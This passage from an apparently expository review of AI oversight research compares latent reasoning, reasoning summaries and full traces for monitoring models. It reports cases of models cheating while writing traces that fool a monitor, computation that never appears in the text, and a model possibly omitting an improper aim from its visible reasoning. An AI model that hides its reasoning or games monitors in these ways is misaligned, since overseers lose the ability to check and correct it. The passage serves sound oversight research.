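The researchers train this choice by starting with complete written solutions and having another model score each token's importance. They keep the top 20 percent of tokens in each step and replace every stretch of other tokens with one latent step. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and, in most of the experiments, shorter reasoning.

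On four sets of math problems, the version built on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 49.1 percent accuracy with about 9 tokens and latent steps per problem. A version that wrote out all its reasoning reached 52.8 percent with about 24 tokens, and Coconut reached 36.8 percent with 8 latent steps. Compared with writing out all the reasoning, the method requires extra training and, on this model, loses a few points of accuracy.

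VITAL's written tokens feed into the model's later steps, unlike a summary produced afterwards. They are mostly useful for checking arithmetic, since numbers make up a much larger share of them than of an ordinary trace.

That emphasis could hide the dosing error. A model like VITAL might write "40", "15" and "600" and leave the unit latent. The reader would see a correct multiplication and no sign of the confusion between pounds and kilograms. The model might also omit an improper aim, such as using up a vial, because stating it would make the answer no more accurate and the reasoning no shorter. Zhou, Su and colleagues did not test whether readers could find faults, and they warn that the method may make a model's behavior less transparent than full written reasoning does.

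A different reward could teach a model to write what a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues tried one on ordinary written traces, giving the model +1 when a monitor correctly judged whether it had cheated and −1 when the monitor was wrong. This kept the monitor accurate in their coding and math tasks. Models rewarded whenever the monitor judged them honest instead learned to cheat while writing traces that fooled it. The first reward requires trainers to know whether the model cheated in every training case, so it would teach a model to expose the faults they had labeled but might not help expose others.

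## Tests of summaries against full written traces

To measure what readers lose when they see only a summary, researchers need a fuller account to compare it with. Written reasoning provides one, so the main experiments comparing summaries, full traces and bare answers use models that write out their steps. None of these experiments tests a model that reasons latently, so they are indirect evidence about latent reasoning. Nobody may have run that comparison on a latent reasoning model yet.

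Summarizing a written trace is probably easier than decoding latent reasoning, because a summarizer starts from text it can read and quote, while a decoder starts from a vector and often invents details. The experiments also measure only what a summarizer cut from a trace. They miss any reasoning the model never wrote down, which may be most of the reasoning in a model like Coconut.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

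In *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?*, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary helps a reader predict if the model's answer is correct. According to Yeadon and colleagues, the benefit of adding a summary or a trace in that study varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

How much a summary helps a reader predict whether the model's answer is right can depend on whether the reader also sees the question. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 90 percent of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 30 percent right. A reader who sees nothing can do no better than predict "right" every time, which is correct for 60 percent of the questions. A reader who sees only the summaries can infer from many false starts that a question was hard. Predicting "right" for the easy questions and "wrong"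 for the hard ones is correct 80 percent of the time. But a reader who sees the question may be able to judge its difficulty directly and reach the same 80 percent without the summary.

Yeadon and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each physics solution fixed and changing only what the monitors received with it. Accuracy also varied widely between monitors. When given the problem and the full solution but no reference answer, the eight monitors averaged 0.637 in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.525 because it flagged almost 95 percent of all solutions, sound or not. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 0.844.

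It isn't clear how much of Fable 5's success came from the written steps. A model that strong can sometimes solve the problem itself and compare answers, and the study did not test a monitor given the problem and the final answer without the steps.

A trusted reference answer helped mainly with solutions whose final answer was wrong, where it nearly erased the difference between strong and weak monitors. Qwen3-32B, which had scored 0.528 without the reference, flagged 96.2 percent of these solutions with it, and Fable 5 flagged 98.8 percent. Monitors that had passed a faulty solution and were then shown the right answer changed their verdict on 94 percent of the solutions with wrong answers, but on only 18 percent of those with a right answer but a false step.

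Monitors also sometimes faulted sound steps. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers told monitors that another model's wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions that monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83 percent of the newly flagged cases the monitor blamed a step inside the solution instead of its conclusion. A misinformed monitor can object to many lines in a full trace, so a verdict that names a particular step still needs checking.

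### People with an answer, a summary or a full trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems styled after the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI system. One group saw only the system's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. A third group saw the full trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

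The researchers used two models and chose ten problems on which both did equally well. Each model got five right, so a person who copied every answer would have scored five.

| What people saw | Problems solved | Their own estimate | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary with answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

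The gap of 0.07 problems between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but the people who saw summaries trusted the system more. Both groups used GPT-5, so a difference between models can't explain the extra trust. Both groups scored above 5, so people in each overruled some of the system's wrong answers, but the summary didn't help them do it more often. They were trying to solve problems, though, and someone auditing the system might read a summary more critically.

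The drop of about 0.7 problems in the full-trace group is statistically solid, but the experiment can't separate the effect of length from other differences. GPT-5 provides only summaries, so Fernandes and colleagues gave this group gpt-oss-20b, an open model that shows everything it writes. Its traces may be harder to follow than GPT-5's would have been. The button also changed the task, because people could move on without looking at the answer.

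The results supported neither of Fernandes and colleagues' predictions, that both formats would raise scores and that summaries would help people most in judging their own performance. All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.74 problems with answers only, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. People were only 5 to 7 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

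*Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) reports a similar effect. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was right. The only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones presented arguments for and against the answer. Such arguments help a reader check the answer, but they don't have to describe how the model reasoned, so they would do little to show whether it used a leaked answer key.

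People seem to find summaries easier to read than full traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated summaries of traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as easier to understand than the full traces. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) called raw traces overly long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions after the model had branched or corrected itself.

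Ease of reading may be part of the problem. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people's overestimates correlated with how appealing they found the system, not with how much they trusted it. They suggest that people mistake ease of reading for understanding. The correlation supports that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### When 150 tokens are enough

A short summary can be as useful as its source if the reader couldn't have used what the summary omits. *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* describes a translation task in which stronger models read 100 worked examples and summarised them for a weaker model, Gemma-3-12B. Gemma reached 40 percent accuracy with all 100 examples. The best summary, written by Claude Opus 4.8 within a 150-token limit, helped Gemma as much as the full set.

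The summary may have left out information that a stronger reader could have learned from the original examples, so the result covers only what one reader could use for one task. The summarizer also drew rules from examples, and such rules may be easier to compress than reasoning that contains a mistake.

The summarizers differed most when some of the examples were wrong. Opus 4.8 often left out a rule if the evidence for it conflicted, so a reader might not learn that the rule was in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept stating rules even when half the examples were incorrect, so a reader could take a doubtful rule as settled. A sentence such as "The examples disagree about where the verb goes" would avoid both problems and would add only a few tokens.

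Providers' summaries can overstate certainty, as Sonnet's can. In an example from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the displayed summary stated a definite value where the model's hidden reasoning contained only a hedged recollection. Li and colleagues had expected summaries to lose hedges. For a monitor looking for overconfidence, losing the hedge is worse than omitting the recollection, because the summary then gives evidence of certainty that the reasoning lacked.

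### Reading the reasoning instead of the actions

The best evidence for giving monitors the full trace comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which covers 13 evaluations in 24 task environments. In some evaluations, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and a monitor has to work out why the model behaved differently. Others use problems with only a few possible solution paths, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

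OpenAI's charts use a score called G-mean², usually defined as the share of positive cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it passes. A monitor that catches 90 percent of positive cases and passes 80 percent of negative cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that read only the model's actions and final output. Monitors also gained more from reasoning longer when they could see the trace. The exceptions included Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, on which monitors did very poorly.

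Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match the performance of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computation. OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend.

This can be consistent with the finding by Lewis-Lim and colleagues that shortened traces mentioned improper influences about as often as the originals did, because the two groups shortened reasoning in different ways. OpenAI varied how much effort a model put into a problem, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to write more concisely. Evidence is necessarily lost when a model does less of its work in writing, but it can remain when the model only leaves out filler.

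OpenAI compared traces with actions and answers, not with summaries, so its results don't show how much of a trace's advantage a summary would keep. In the closest test, researchers asked four of OpenAI's models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The models still had access to the original prompt, reasoning and answer. Monitors improved more when they read the new reasoning a model wrote before replying than when they read only its reply.

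OpenAI concludes that the models are not forthcoming in what they tell the user but reveal more in their reasoning. The researchers tested only a few kinds of question and call the results preliminary. Still, the models' replies were less useful to a monitor than the reasoning behind them, even though the models had that reasoning available when they replied. A model that reasons latently would probably have more difficulty describing its own process, because it has no text to consult.

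### Right answers with invalid steps

A complete record of what a model wrote may still not be a valid argument for its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* with artificial math problems for which a program can check every step. The program has a list of the quantities in each problem and which of them each step should use.

In one of the problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). A valid trace finds the number of organs in one manatee by adding its glands and ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea gets the same total, because the numbers of manatees and glands are both 21, but it has added animals to organs. The summary "Added up the organs in each manatee and multiplied by the number of manatees" would seem to fit either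 trace, and both would seem to pass a check of the arithmetic.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model about the size of GPT-2 on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. At 15 operations, 0.5 percent of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, the model answered 2,376 problems correctly, and 750 of those answers (31.6 percent) came with an invalid trace.

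Of the 750 invalid traces, 51 percent contained no error that a reader could find in the trace alone. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Nearly all the others were malformed, so a reader would probably have noticed. None contained an arithmetic error.

The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they scrambled the text of the first tenth of each trace's sentences. The model learned to write a scrambled opening, and none of its traces passed the check. It still answered as accurately as the model trained on clean traces, even on the hardest problems. The scrambled text kept the original names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact, which may be why the model could still use the trace.

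In another version, they paired each training problem with a trace from a different problem. This model correctly answered 82 percent of problems within the training range, but this is little evidence that the borrowed traces helped, because a model they trained to give only the answer scored 88 percent.

Even a trace's tidiness may come from the model's training examples. At 15 operations, 99.9 percent of the clean model's traces left out every unneeded quantity. The figure was only 40 percent after training on traces that calculated everything in the problem. A reader of a short, direct trace can't assume that the model worked out beforehand which steps it needed.

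The models were small and the problems artificial, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to the most capable systems. An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. The traces were almost perfectly reliable within the training range but less reliable outside it, even though nothing in the training rewarded concealment. This is a reason to test traces again on harder or unfamiliar tasks.

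In larger reasoning models, many false steps make no difference to the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that models don't use most of the errors in their traces to derive the final answer, often because they abandon the path that contains the error. Yeadon and colleagues found much the same in the physics solutions that had a right answer and a false step. A monitor that checks every step will therefore flag many real errors that didn't affect the answer, and *ReasoningFlow* warns that such checks are likely to be poor predictors of whether the final answer is right.

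### Computation that leaves no text

Some computation doesn't appear in the trace at all. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer immediately after a run of irrelevant tokens. The run was the same for every question, so it contained nothing about the problem. Many models still became more accurate on simple synthetic tasks such as multiplication.

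The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning. In one setting they persisted when the researchers prevented the irrelevant tokens from drawing on the question, so extra work on the problem can't fully explain them. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that models use this ability to evade a monitor in realistic conditions. But their result shows that a model's text doesn't always contain a sign of every computation that affects its answer.

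A trace can also lag behind the hidden states. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares three ways to estimate a model's final answer partway through a trace: applying a probe to the hidden states, forcing the model to answer at once, and asking another model, the monitor, to infer the answer from the text so far. According to Baherwani and colleagues, this research found that the hidden states revealed the final answer far earlier than a monitor could detect it in the text. A monitor could therefore read several paragraphs of apparent deliberation after the model had in effect settled on an answer.

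Other experiments show that the content of the written reasoning usually matters. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B partway through its reasoning on multiple-choice questions and had it answer. Accuracy was 50.4 percent with no reasoning, 60.0 percent after 512 tokens, 70.8 percent after 2,048 and 76.6 percent after 8,192. When they replaced the partial trace with one of equal length from another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 points for gpt-oss-20b.

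*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar test that swaps in traces of similar length from other questions. The swap lowered the average probability of the original answer in every model tested.

Swapping in another question's trace, though, both removes the right text and adds text that may mislead the model. Carlon and colleagues found that random tokens did less harm than a swapped trace, so some of the drop probably came from the misleading text. The models clearly use what they write, but the size of the drop doesn't directly measure how much of their reasoning the trace contains.

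### Wrong verdicts with the full trace

Li and colleagues' jury of three OpenAI models scored 42 percent even with the full trace and a reference answer, below the 53 percent from always choosing the most common grade. The models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, voted on whether a vulnerability existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The researchers chose examples for the jury from 30 cases and tested it on 59 others.

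The jury also fell below the same kind of baseline on analyses by two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B, so the failure wasn't specific to the model that wrote the traces. When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence from the code for each condition that a vulnerability needs, it stopped accepting bad analyses but labeled almost no analyses as correct. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury did slightly better than the baseline for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance.

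The traces may have described the reasoning accurately even though these verdicts were poor. When Li and colleagues altered the smaller model's hidden states along a direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that what the trace described had some influence on the answer.

In their other case study, the researchers gave models factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the trace may not have helped the monitor. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like evidence that reading traces helps.

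*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which wordy traces made weaker models worse at oversight. It proposes testing whether a trace is readable by giving a weaker model the first part and seeing whether it can continue successfully. A trace could pass this test and still be false, but if a weaker model can't continue the trace, it may not be able to check it either.

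### When written steps help

Written steps have the clearest advantage over a summary when the fault is in a particular line that the reader can check against something else, as with the misread weight in the dosing example. The evidence from the physics solutions suggests that a weak monitor gains little from the steps alone.

OpenAI's evaluations give good evidence that traces are more useful than actions and answers alone for detecting the use of hints, cheating and other improper motives. We don't yet know whether they are also more useful than a good summary. One sentence can reveal that a model copied an answer key, so an honest summarizer that looked for such things might preserve most of the benefit. An experiment could settle this by giving the same monitor the same cases with the answer alone, with a summary and with the full trace, using cases where the answer doesn't reveal the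 fault.

The model must also have used the steps to reach its answer. Swapping or editing the trace partly tests this. Developers would have to repeat the test on tasks harder than those in training, where Puduppully and colleagues found that valid traces became less common.

People may be able to use long traces if they don't have to read them from start to finish. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants described a model's strategy better with an interactive view than with the raw trace (median scores of 1.5 and 1.0 on a three-point scale). The experiment tested whether people understood the strategy, not whether they could find a mistake in it.

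*Reasoning Jury* (2026) divides a trace into numbered steps and has a panel of models tie every objection to one of them, so that a person can check that step to see whether the objection is right. This would help with the false alarms that Yeadon and colleagues produced by giving monitors a wrong reference answer, because a person could check the disputed step and find it sound. A decoder could number its descriptions of latent steps in the same way, but a person checking an objection would see only the decoder's wording and couldn't tell from it whether the model or the decoder had made the mistake.
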